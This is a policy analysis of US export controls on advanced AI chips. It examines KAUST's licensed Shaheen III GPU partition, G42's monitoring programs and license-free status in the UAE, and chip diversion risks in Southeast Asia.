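The program's guidelines were still in the regulations in late August 2026. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and amended the part of the EAR that contains the data center program. The rescission should remove the universal and national approvals, which the AI Diffusion Rule created, although Morrison Foerster describes the new rule as removing "most of" the old one. BIS's summary of the new rule does not mention the October 2024 program. That program's legal status is uncertain because the rescission could have restored its original terms or ended data center approvals altogether.

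### Whether the bargain was a good one

Under the program, BIS could suspend or revoke all or part of an operator's approval for a breach, without proving a crime. The operator would then need a license for each shipment again. An operator that refused an inspector would therefore have risked delays to its next delivery.

The penalty was limited, because a company that never applied could still seek ordinary licenses, and the rule stated that a company BIS turned down could too. Avoiding the average two-month wait for a license is worth much more to an operator that buys chips every month than to one that builds a single cluster. The second operator might reasonably apply for one license rather than disclose its potential customers.

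Getting approved also took time. The January 2025 text set a 30-day target for deciding complete applications from universal operators, but no target for national operators. Universal operators also had to notify BIS of a new data center 180 days before any chips went there. That is about three times the average wait for a license, though they could give notice while the building was still under construction.

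BIS did not separately estimate how long the program's applications would take. It counted them under a general category for export forms, which assumes 29.4 minutes per submission. An operator could not have described its ownership, customers, network and security plans in that time, and preparing those documents would have been expensive for a small company. The application would also have been dangerous if leaked, because it described the site's defenses and the network they protected.

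The BIS rule also released the operator from the conditions attached to an item if that item stopped needing a license for the data center's location. Officials could still review the records of earlier shipments, and the operator remained liable for earlier violations. Officials could therefore have investigated who used the chips before the change, but a condition barring certain customers would have lapsed even if the same chips were still running.

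BIS could have avoided this by making the conditions last as long as the operator kept the chips, even if the license requirement was removed. Operators would have found that harder to accept, since they would have had to keep reporting after their competitors no longer needed licenses. BIS would also have needed another penalty for refusing an inspection, because it could no longer threaten to bring back a license requirement it had abolished for everyone.

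## The KAUST supercomputer in Saudi Arabia: an outside consultant checks its use

BIS approved no data center under its 2024 program, but it licensed a large shipment of AI chips to a university in Saudi Arabia that monitors its users closely. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) runs a supercomputer called Shaheen III, which has two partitions. One uses ordinary processors (CPUs), and the other has 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with an H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind companies use to train AI models. According to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer*, the university took ownership of the GPUs from the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), in October 2025 under BIS license conditions and planned to open them to researchers in early 2026.

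BIS does not publish export licenses, so the best public evidence of what this one requires comes from the university's rules and job advertisements, and from *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by Alvarez & Marsal, the consulting firm that the Commerce Department approved to oversee the GPU partition's security.

### How a project gets onto the machine

KAUST has had terms of use for its supercomputers since 2009. The March 2024 version restricts the machines to education and to research in a short list of fields, including solar energy, desalination, clean combustion, crops, Red Sea ecology and genomics (KAUST, 2024). It forbids national security and intelligence work, and any work on weapons, missiles or drones that could deliver weapons.

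A research group from outside the university must submit an application for the whole organization signed by a senior manager, an individual application from each person who will use the machine, and a proposal written by the project's leader. The university checks the organization and the users against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with several other blacklists.

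Large projects then go through the reviews described in KAUST's *Shaheen III Access* (2025). Staff scientists check that the program is ready to run, reviewers judge the science, and a committee decides on proposals each month. KAUST faculty need only the staff review for a small first project or a newly developed program, up to 2 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour). The whole CPU partition can do that much work in a little over two hours, but a computer at the 2,000-MTOPS threshold that Congress set in 1997 would have needed centuries.

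Applicants for these small projects fill out KAUST's *Development Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025), where they list each investigator's citizenship, every program the team will use and what it does, and the size and length of a typical job. They answer seven yes-or-no questions about topics such as weapons research and sponsors that restrict publication or exclude people by nationality. They must also describe how the team plans to use its results, certify that their answers are accurate, and report any changes.

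Once a project starts, its leader must report to the university at least every three months. The report covers everything the team has done on the machine, its progress against the schedule, when it expects to finish and what else it needs. Staff can compare the report with the proposal and the machine's job records. If a team proposed jobs on 100 nodes (individual computers within the machine) for two hours and then ran jobs on 1,000 nodes for a day, staff could ask why. The officials who visited license-free supercomputers in the 1990s had no such baseline.

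Under the March 2024 terms, users also consent to the university monitoring and recording their use and communications, as far as the law allows. If the university detects possible illegal activity, it may pass the evidence to law enforcement or third parties without telling the users.

Even with all this information, staff can miss misuse, because permitted and forbidden research often need the same software. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (October 2024) added fluid dynamics and particle transport to the fields permitted on the CPU partition. Fluid dynamics work on aircraft is hard to tell from work on missiles, as it was on the Israeli universities' Cray. Particle transport, the simulation of how particles such as neutrons move through matter, is used for nuclear weapons as well as reactors. If someone misused either kind of software,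 the job records would still show the program named in the proposal, running at about the expected size, and staff would have to open the input files to notice.

Academic publishing provides a further check. KAUST requires researchers to credit the supercomputer in their papers, so a team that uses a lot of computing time and publishes nothing should stand out. But it could take years to notice the missing papers, and honest projects sometimes fail and publish nothing too.

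### Rules for the AI chips

The October 2024 procedures cover only the CPU partition and Ibex, a smaller cluster. The GH200 chips have their own access policy, and KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*, describes some of its effects. Users log in with a password and a second identity check, then work through a virtual desktop, a remote screen that the university controls. An operator can configure such a desktop to stop users from copying files to their own laptops. According to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), users also have separate login names for this partition, and its storage is encrypted.

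KAUST restricts access for users traveling in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Anyone off campus must connect through the university's private network, so the university can see their network address. A traveler could disguise that address by first connecting through a commercial service in another country.

Each user can have up to 64 GPUs. Anyone who wants more must justify the request and show that the program runs efficiently at that size. KAUST probably adopted this limit to share the machine fairly, but it also makes some kinds of misuse harder. Alvarez & Marsal cite a figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on a restricted version of the H100. At the same speed, a user with 64 GPUs would need about five years, while all 2,800 GPUs would need about six weeks. The limit offers less protection against weapons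 calculations, many of which need far less computing.

KAUST's detailed rules on AI models are not public, but the university has advertised for people to help apply them. The advertisement *AI/ML Support Analyst* lists "AI model and artifact control reviews" among the duties. *AI/ML Support Automation Analyst* also includes maintaining model registries, which are databases that record the versions of trained models. *Senior Secure Platform Specialist*, an advertisement for a security engineer, lists knowledge of "license-bound workload constraints" among the qualifications, so the license probably restricts some kinds of computing job.

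Alvarez & Marsal confirm that the license required controls on AI models. They report that KAUST gave these controls to its existing research computing bodies, including an evaluation committee from 2009. The controls are necessary because someone could copy model weights off the cluster, and inspecting the chips would not reveal where the weights went. A registry of models helps only if researchers record every model, including any they would rather hide.

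The university also employs people to check where hardware is and who uses it. KAUST's *Data Center Hardware & Equipment Specialist* describes a job that includes tracking hardware and updating the equipment register. KAUST has also advertised for an export compliance manager to screen users and administrators against government lists and the license conditions, review proposals and collect evidence of compliance. KAUST's *Export Compliance Coordinator* (2026) describes another job, which includes helping to prepare regulatory filings and document incidents. Even a researcher who wants a single GPU for a desktop workstation needs approval under KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*.

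### The outside consultant

KAUST does much of the daily checking itself. The Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal's national security practice as the "third-party security consultant" for the GPU partition. Randall Cook, a former federal prosecutor who co-founded the practice, holds the role.

Alvarez & Marsal's paper discloses Commerce's approval but not who selected the firm, who pays it, which records it can inspect or who receives its reports. In its general recommendations, the firm lists "third-party engagement" among the largest compliance costs of an AI program, so the operator probably pays. The firm also recommends giving the consultant enough access to check compliance continuously and making the results visible to the licensing authority, in this case BIS. The arrangement at KAUST may differ from these recommendations.

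The reliability of the consultant's approval depends equally on the firm's independence and its access to records. If the university pays the firm and can dismiss it freely, the firm has a reason to be lenient, though a weaker one if Commerce must approve any replacement. A consultant who reads job logs alongside proposals could notice that a project has drifted from its stated purpose, while one who reads only the compliance office's summaries would mostly be checking paperwork.

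The consultant's access also raises confidentiality concerns, because project proposals contain unpublished research ideas and KAUST marks the completed forms confidential. Researchers may more readily accept a private consultant contractually bound to secrecy than a foreign official. But a consulting firm has other clients, some of whom may compete with the people it monitors.

Alvarez & Marsal wants outside verifiers to take part "from design through operations", so the same firm could help design the controls and later judge whether they work. American rules generally bar auditors of public companies from reviewing their own work. Alvarez & Marsal acknowledges that the role needs safeguards against conflicts of interest, and proposes accreditation for verifiers.

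KAUST's arrangement is still better than the one for IBM's weather supercomputer in China, where an employee of the seller read the logs. Alvarez & Marsal did not make or sell Shaheen III, so it has less reason to protect the sale.

### The firm's claims about results, cost and time

Alvarez & Marsal argues that outside verification should become a regular part of the largest and riskiest AI projects abroad. The firm discloses that it could sell this service and asks readers to take that into account. Its two main examples of success, KAUST and the Emirati company G42, both come from its team's own work. The team helped design G42's monitoring system while at another firm.

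The firm cites the GPU partition's speed, which ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026, and its support for advanced research as evidence that the controls at KAUST work. This is good evidence that the controls left the machine usable, but not that they would catch a violation. The paper doesn't report figures that could help show that, such as how many users KAUST had refused, how many jobs it had stopped or how many incidents it had investigated.

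The firm also writes that the project met the timelines of BIS, the manufacturer and KAUST's research plan. But Lee (2023), in *HPC AI Activities at KAUST and the Middle East*, said the GPU partition would start operating in 2024, at least a year before researchers were due to use it. Licensing may not have caused the delay, but the project must have met later timelines than the one Lee gave.

Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a "median" large AI program that starts without the necessary staff takes 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified production at scale. They put the cost at a single-digit percentage of the program's total cost of ownership, which could be anywhere from $10 million to more than $90 million on a $1 billion program.

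The firm publishes no data behind either estimate. It describes KAUST and G42 as "not yet a population", so it is unclear which programs the median refers to. Both organizations had backing from heads of state, years to plan and individually negotiated license conditions, and KAUST already had a review committee. The firm also sells compliance work, which gives it a reason to make compliance look affordable. It expects the main constraint to be a shortage of people who understand export law, AI security and cloud computing. This warning is more convincing, and KAUST's many job advertisements are consistent with it.

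### What a commercial cloud could copy

Commercial data centers will hold far more chips than KAUST. The US Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that Humain, a Saudi AI company, could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are newer and faster than KAUST's chips. That is 12.5 times as many chips as in KAUST's GPU partition. Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to the approval.

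A company like Humain could track its hardware, screen its staff and customers, and require a second identity check at login, much as KAUST does. But it could not expect customers to describe their plans to a scientific committee, report every three months, or let it record their communications. They may be developing products in secret, and many will never publish anything an outsider could compare with their chip use.

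Alvarez & Marsal concede that checking use at scale is "only partially solved". An operator can inspect what goes into and comes out of a job, but this conflicts with its promises of confidentiality and with data protection laws. It can also try to infer the use from measurements of how the machine runs, without reading the data. Either way, if the operator's direct customer sells an AI service to others, the operator may not know who they are.

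The 64-GPU limit is easier to adapt. A cloud provider could let small customers rent chips after ordinary screening, but ask anyone who wants a large block to declare what the chips are for and how long they are expected to run. This would spare most customers extra paperwork and concentrate the checks on jobs that could train a powerful model. The provider would also have to add up the chips rented by related companies, or a customer could stay below the limit by opening several accounts.

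The provider could also leave some of the checking to institutions that know their own users. KAUST checks its own users when it rents cloud compute. Its *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) covers 128 rented GPUs, which only approved individuals at the university may use. They must explain why they need the chips, accept that the university will log all their activity, and not involve outside collaborators, even informally. This works if the customer is an established university, but a front company could lie on the same forms.

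### If the license requirement ended

Much of KAUST's monitoring depends on the license. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the university based its controls directly on the BIS conditions. If these chips no longer needed a license for export to Saudi Arabia, the conditions would presumably lapse, and the university might no longer have to keep a consultant.

KAUST's own terms of use would remain, but it wrote them to follow American law and can change them. In March 2024, it limited Ibex to the same short list of research fields as Shaheen III. By October, it allowed Ibex users to do any research that university policy, export rules and license conditions did not prohibit. If the license conditions ended, that rule would become looser without anyone rewriting it. In the October document, KAUST also promises to revise the terms whenever export policy or license conditions change.

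The Part 744 rules on listed users and weapons work would still apply. KAUST's ban on all military, national security and intelligence work appears to be broader than those rules, so the university could probably relax part of the ban without breaking American law.

KAUST would still have practical reasons to cooperate, because it will want newer chips and needs parts for the ones it has. KAUST's *Data Center Inventory & Deployment Specialist* mentions a stock of spares that includes items under American export controls. BIS could make both chips and parts hard to obtain by putting the university on the Entity List. That would be a drastic step against a leading university in a friendly country, so KAUST might reasonably doubt that BIS would do it over a late report or a dismissed consultant.

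A contract would be a more practical way to continue the monitoring. As a condition of the sale, HPE could have required KAUST to keep its logs, quarterly reports and outside consultant for as long as it ran the chips, even if the license requirement ended. If the sales contract doesn't include this promise, the next good opportunity to ask for it is when KAUST wants to buy more chips.

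## The United Arab Emirates in 2026: license-free chips and G42's own monitoring

In July 2026, BIS ended the license requirement for AI chips bought by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that had spent more than two years tightening its security to satisfy American officials. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42. Its subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud services and AI data centers. The new rule does not require either company to monitor its chips, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027, which gives both a reason to keep monitoring until then.

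### Chips under license

In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to G42. It approved a sale to Humain in Saudi Arabia on the same day and on the same terms. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify. It said BIS was engaging with the companies about the requirements, so officials may still have been settling the details.

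G42 wanted to own advanced chips, not just rent time on an American company's chips. In October 2025, after the administration had reportedly left G42 out of a deal for Nvidia exports, a spokesperson argued that it had the protocols to house and own the chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Ownership makes verification harder because an owner can sell or move the chips, whereas an American company renting them out would notice if they disappeared.

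The approved chips would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis on the law and policy website Just Security. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. By July 2026 it had received only a "first batch" of unstated size, so G42 had little time to show that its monitoring worked on these chips before the license requirement ended.

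An earlier round of licensing gives some idea of the unpublished conditions. In late 2024, around the time Washington reportedly licensed Nvidia chips for a Microsoft-operated data center in the UAE, American scholars visited the country. G42 showed some of them documents listing its license duties, which they describe in the CSIS report *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. G42 had to observe Entity List restrictions, accept inspections, keep records, monitor computer security and tell BIS if it broke the rules. The 2025 licenses probably imposed similar duties, perhaps stricter ones, since G42 would own the chips.

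### The Microsoft agreement of 2024

In April 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion investment deal that included an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Despite the agreement's name, the embassy describes the two governments as consulting on it, not as parties to it, which would mean that only the companies could enforce it.

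CSIS summarizes press reports about some of the terms, under which G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. The surveillance ban responded to a real risk, because G42 had reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm linked to the hacking and monitoring of journalists and activists.

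The same reports described US Defense Department contractors auditing the Microsoft-operated data centers for security gaps that China could exploit. Such an audit tests whether an intruder can break in, but it would not detect an authorized customer using the chips for something forbidden.

G42's documents also listed more than 100 controls that it had voluntarily adopted from a catalog the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for government computer systems. G42 checked its customers' identities and backgrounds, paying particular attention to any that trained the most advanced AI models.

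The visitors toured one data center and found no reason to doubt the companies' claim that its security matched ordinary American commercial standards. But the UAE embassy had helped arrange the trip, and the visitors concluded they could not judge the controls without far more technical detail. They also questioned whether commercial-grade security would be enough against a foreign intelligence service.

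They were more skeptical about G42's break with China. G42 had removed Chinese equipment that one representative valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials told the visitors that their staff had watched some of the removal. But G42's Chinese investments had reportedly moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. It is far easier for an inspector to confirm that Huawei equipment has left a building than to confirm that a former business partner has lost its influence.

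### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 calls its security program for licensed chips the Regulated Technology Environment. Alex Trafton, a former national security consultant, led its introduction and later became Core42's security chief, according to AI Infra Summit's *Alex Trafton*. G42 says it developed the program under the guidance of both governments and followed NIST's principles. The program restricts access to buildings and computer systems, screens staff, logs activity continuously and separates the regulated hardware from other hardware.

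These controls would make it hard to carry servers out of the building unnoticed, and they should identify which employees and customers used the chips. How useful they are for checking what the chips were used for depends on whether the logs record more than accounts and chip-hours.

In May 2025, the website UAE Perspectives said the program would also include regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments. G42's release on the November approval, which AAP published as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, described the program as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Neither description named an auditor.

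After the American and Emirati governments met on March 26, 2026, the State Department described the program as "already operational", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). This confirms from outside G42 that the program exists, although the department was also promoting the partnership. An operational program can still miss violations, so a published audit or a count of refused customers would be better evidence of how well this one worked.

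Alvarez & Marsal, whose team helped build the program, describes the models JAIS 2 and Med42 as products of G42's monitored infrastructure and credits the Assurance Compute Framework with producing them. But G42 announced the framework only in February 2026, and the firm's own citations date Med42 to October 2023 and JAIS 2 to December 2025. The firm also mentions Core42's Maximus supercomputer, but that machine is in Buffalo, New York, so running it is weak evidence about how G42 would monitor exported ones.

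### The Assurance Compute Framework

In its February 2026 announcement, G42 declared only an "intent to develop and implement" the framework. G42 would continue the existing security program and add to it a "common operating picture" and cryptographic tracking of how customers use the chips.

"Common operating picture" is a military term for a single display that several parties share. G42's version would continuously show where its American AI chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorized, though this would only partly show how they were used. G42 promised to verify location and physical control but named no method. The method matters because a display that relied only on the operator's inventory would repeat any errors in it.

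G42 also planned to track use at the "token level", but did not specify which kind of token it meant. The term could refer to the small pieces of text that a language model reads or writes, in which case G42 would be measuring how much work each customer's models did. It could also refer to the credentials that admit users to a computer system, which would let G42 link each job to an account. Under either meaning, a customer could still do weapons research through an approved account.

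A digital signature on each record would make it difficult to alter the record later without detection. But if G42 controlled the equipment that wrote and signed the records, it could still sign a false one. American officials would need to check the display against an independent source, such as surprise inspections.

Official descriptions disagree about whether the common operating picture exists:

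- In November 2025, G42 wrote that its chip license built on one that the two countries had already developed.
- In February 2026, it announced that it intended to establish one.
- In late March, according to the State Department, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" one. The two governments also agreed to hold technical exchanges about it, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.
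- In June, the UAE proposed a platform with the same functions to the members of Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports.

The UAE embassy's undated page on the partnership says G42 is "piloting" the system. An Emirati official, writing for the embassy about the Pax Silica summit, claimed in the present tense that the system gives American partners continuous visibility. Most likely, G42 had a pilot running by the summer of 2026 and its supporters described it as the finished system.

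It is also unclear who can see the data. The embassy mentions "US partners", which could mean government agencies or companies such as Microsoft. G42 promised "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which might mean a live feed, a quarterly summary or a phone contact. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 had agreed to build a system that "could allow" American policymakers total transparency. Neither the embassy, G42 nor Helberg named an agency with a right to see the records.

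Helberg also described the framework as a pilot "on a voluntary basis". G42 still needed licenses in February, so volunteering was a sensible way to get more.

### Who can now buy chips without a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule took effect on July 10, 2026, without the usual notice and public comment, as export control law allows. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support during the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. BIS also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centers.

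In the Federal Register text, BIS added that the UAE had become a regional leader in export controls. This is the reason most relevant to diversion, because Emirati customs and police can stop shipments that American officials cannot. The other reasons explain why Washington wanted to reward the UAE, but they are little evidence of how well G42 would guard its chips.

A new section of the regulations, supplement no. 8 to part 740, lists the approved entities. Some can also use a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many dual-use goods and some military ones.

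| Approved entity | Advanced computing items without a license | STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | yes | yes | none |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | yes | no | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | yes | yes | none |

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. The planned 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE data center would hold about 350,000 GB300s, and the full 5-gigawatt campus around it about 1.75 million, if each chip uses as much power as Just Security's figures imply. The November 2025 license covered a fiftieth of the campus total.

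The government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors, so MGX, a state-backed investment firm, still needs licenses, although BIS promised to review applications involving it favorably. BIS can attach reporting duties to a license involving MGX, but not to a shipment for the country's largest AI company.

BIS also approved all the subsidiaries of the American companies, but it named only Core42 and one other G42 subsidiary. Khazna, the G42 company that builds data centers for Microsoft in the UAE, is not on the list. As of 2021, e&, a state telecommunications company that works with Huawei, owned 40 percent of Khazna. Khazna can presumably own the building that houses G42's chips, but a seller would be unwise to treat it as an approved user of the chips.

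The final recipient and "all end users" must be approved entities. If customers who rented chips over a network counted as end users, G42 could have rented only to other approved entities. BIS did not address in the rule whether they counted, and its long-standing position was that selling access to computing power was not an export. G42 could therefore probably have rented its license-free chips to companies that could not have bought them, at least until a November 2026 rule on remote access, which also applies to approved entities.

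Other companies can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which help review ordinary licenses, have no stated role. The deadline is about half the average wait for an ordinary license, even though an approved company may then receive an unlimited number of chips.

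### What the rule requires of them

The rule does not require an approved entity to monitor its chips, report on them, hire an outside auditor or admit an inspector. BIS did not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or the Assurance Compute Framework. Trafton's biography says the Regulated Technology Environment underpinned the rule, and officials may well have had it in mind, but G42 could shut it down without violating the rule.

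Under the text, BIS considers an applicant's security before approval. BIS wrote that it would assess a company's compliance capabilities and track record, at least when the company wanted to use STA, but it published no minimum standard. The guidelines for the 2024 data center program already set out security duties that BIS could have copied into supplement no. 8.

G42's and Core42's chips need no license, so only the general duties to file exports and keep records apply, and these fall mainly on the seller. The filing duty that comes with STA does not cover the chips, because neither company can use STA.

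BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year, for all kinds of goods, and to save applicants $950 in paperwork. The change is more significant than these figures suggest, because each application was an opportunity to set conditions, and a single one could have covered tens of thousands of chips.

The bans in Part 744 on listed users and on certain weapons work still apply, though the rule narrowed them for the UAE. BIS moved the country out of a group it watches for missile development, so some restrictions on supplying rocket and drone projects with a range of at least 300 kilometers no longer apply there. The Emirati armed forces are an approved entity. An officer who found military work on a cluster would therefore need to know which military and what kind of weapon it was for before calling it a violation.

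BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with the authorities there to monitor trade. The officer can try to visit a license-free cluster, but the rule does not require G42 to allow the visit. In the first year of mandatory checks in the 1990s, officials had only 20 fast computers to visit in the UAE, and they visited about half of them. A modern AI campus has far too many chips for one officer to count.

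The war has made visits even harder. Iranian drones and missiles have struck data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. When Just Security published its analysis, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Because a missile strike can be a legitimate explanation for missing hardware, a dishonest operator could blame one for hardware that went missing for another reason.

### What still obliges G42 to monitor

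The licenses for the first batch of chips contained conditions that have probably lost most of their force. Just Security describes the limits on Chinese remote access as having come from export licenses that no longer apply. G42 would still be liable for any violations it committed while the conditions were in force, and BIS could ask for the records.

The Microsoft agreement should have survived, because a contract between companies does not end when an export rule changes. Its reported terms concern Microsoft's own technology and the data centers it operates, so they may not cover chips that G42 buys directly from Nvidia and rents to other customers. Microsoft also decides whether to enforce the terms against G42, which builds data centers for it and in which it has invested $1.5 billion.

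Export law gives G42 an indirect reason to monitor its customers. G42 would face serious penalties if it knowingly let a prohibited customer use its chips, and customer checks and logs help it avoid doing so. But the law punishes the violation and leaves the company to choose its own precautions, so G42 could drop the display for American officials and still screen its customers.

Cost, however, gives G42 a reason to loosen its controls. A G42 executive told the CSIS visitors that compliance made its costs too high and was driving customers to competitors with looser controls. The executive wanted Washington to apply the same requirements worldwide. In 2026 Washington instead removed them from G42 without creating a common standard, so the company can now match its competitors by monitoring less.

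Some customers may insist on strong security. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in Stargate UAE, and an AI developer would not want to put its model weights in a building with weak access controls. But the developer has much less reason to care whether G42 tells American officials about other customers, and may even prefer that G42 tell them nothing about the developer's own use.

Diplomatic pressure also helps. Helberg testified that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China when the United States raised them. But officials must first have a concern to raise, and they now have fewer reports that could alert them to one.

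In November 2026, the UAE also joined the United States and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The declaration can encourage the UAE to supervise G42, but placing a duty on the company would normally require an Emirati law or an American rule.

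### Objections to the rule

Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and the risks to national security. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reposted CNBC story, reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Just Security adds that Sheikh Tahnoun had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. These reports don't prove that the payments influenced BIS, but they strengthen the case for checks that don't depend on one administration's willingness to use them.

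Just Security's main criticism is that the United States received so little in return. Its analysts found no sign of new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions over China and Russia. They warned that China might find it easier to use American chips remotely through the Gulf, and that Washington now had less visibility and authority to protect model weights there from theft. The November rule has since given BIS new legal powers over remote access, but the rule alone does not identify G42's customers to BIS.

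Critics of licensing argue that it had become slow and political, and that delays also harm security. A senior Microsoft representative told the CSIS visitors that Huawei was using the wait for American chips to win back Emirati customers. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has argued that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security and that some commentary about it was inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

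Faster deliveries may well keep the UAE tied to American suppliers, but BIS could have sped them up and still required reports. It could have approved G42 by name, dropped the license requirement for each shipment, and required an inventory, a customer list and an annual audit in supplement no. 8. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already pointed to missing oversight mechanisms in the Gulf deals of 2024 and 2025. The July rule removed one of the few mechanisms that existed.

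### The decision due by April 2027

G42's strongest reason to keep monitoring is that its approval will soon expire. BIS explained in the introduction to the rule that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to keep their status if they had not become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. If G42 expects to apply, it would be unwise to end the monitoring a few months earlier, because the monitoring is its best evidence of good behavior.

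Supplement no. 8, the binding text, instead ends both companies' approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it does not mention their nationality. BIS could therefore extend the approval of a company that was still Emirati, or let it lapse for one that had become American.

BIS did not define a "U.S. company" in the rule either. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Majority American ownership could give the US government more power over the company, especially if its executives and records moved to the United States. Registering a holding company in Delaware would not by itself change who controls the chips.

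Becoming an American company could also weaken the pressure on G42 to monitor. Approvals for the American companies on the list don't expire and cover every subsidiary, and those companies can use STA. If BIS moved G42 to that part of the list, G42 would get the same terms and no longer face scheduled reviews. BIS could still remove it, but officials would have to start that process themselves and find grounds for it with less information than they had before.

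In September 2026, Core42 agreed with the UAE Cyber Security Council to develop a cloud platform for the government's Secret and Top-Secret workloads, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). The UAE might let American officials confirm how many chips serve that platform and where they are, but it is unlikely to show any foreigner the users' names or the logs.

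G42 could keep such work on separate hardware and report only the number and location of those chips, while giving fuller records for its commercial clusters. BIS would have to limit the amount of this secret hardware, because otherwise G42 could move customers onto it to avoid reporting on them. BIS could set these terms, along with a new expiry date, in the notice that extends the approval. It adopted the July rule without waiting for public comment, so it could presumably add reporting duties just as quickly.

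## Southeast Asia and the November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, BIS enforced no general license requirement for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. A company there could buy large numbers of chips and rent them to Chinese customers without first being reviewed and approved by name, as G42 was before BIS dropped its license requirement. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licenses for most chip sales to these countries. It also makes data center operators around the world responsible for noticing when a large customer is Chinese-owned, even if they received the chips long before they took on the customer.

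### A year of doubt about Chinese-owned buyers

BIS's November 2023 license requirement covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, because it applied to any buyer whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) was in China. Without that coverage, a Chinese company could have registered a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur and bought chips as a local firm.

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether this older requirement still applied. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule had also codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance, and nobody could be certain those parts were still valid. A cautious exporter would have kept applying for licenses to sell to Chinese-owned buyers, but a bolder one could have argued that the 2023 requirement had become part of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and that BIS had stopped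 enforcing both.

BIS rejected that argument in its guidance of May 31, 2026. On BIS's reading, any unlicensed sale to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary in the previous year had been illegal.

Finding those sales would be slow. The exporters had filed no license applications for them, and an export filing names the recipient but not necessarily its parent company. BIS would have to research each buyer's ownership individually or wait for exporters to report the sales themselves. An exporter accused of a violation could also cite the year BIS took to answer as evidence that its own mistake was honest.

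### Why nobody could count the diverted chips

Nvidia sells most of its data center chips to users through distributors, server makers and cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out that a chip becomes much harder to trace once it is inside a server. Each company in the chain knows its own supplier and customer but may not know where the chip ends up.

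Governments also have trouble tracing where exported servers end up. In early 2025, Singapore investigated Dell and Super Micro servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The Standard's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* reports that the minister responsible, K. Shanmugam, did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for more information. The exporting country's customs records show that a server left, but investigators need the receiving country's records to find out whether it stayed there.

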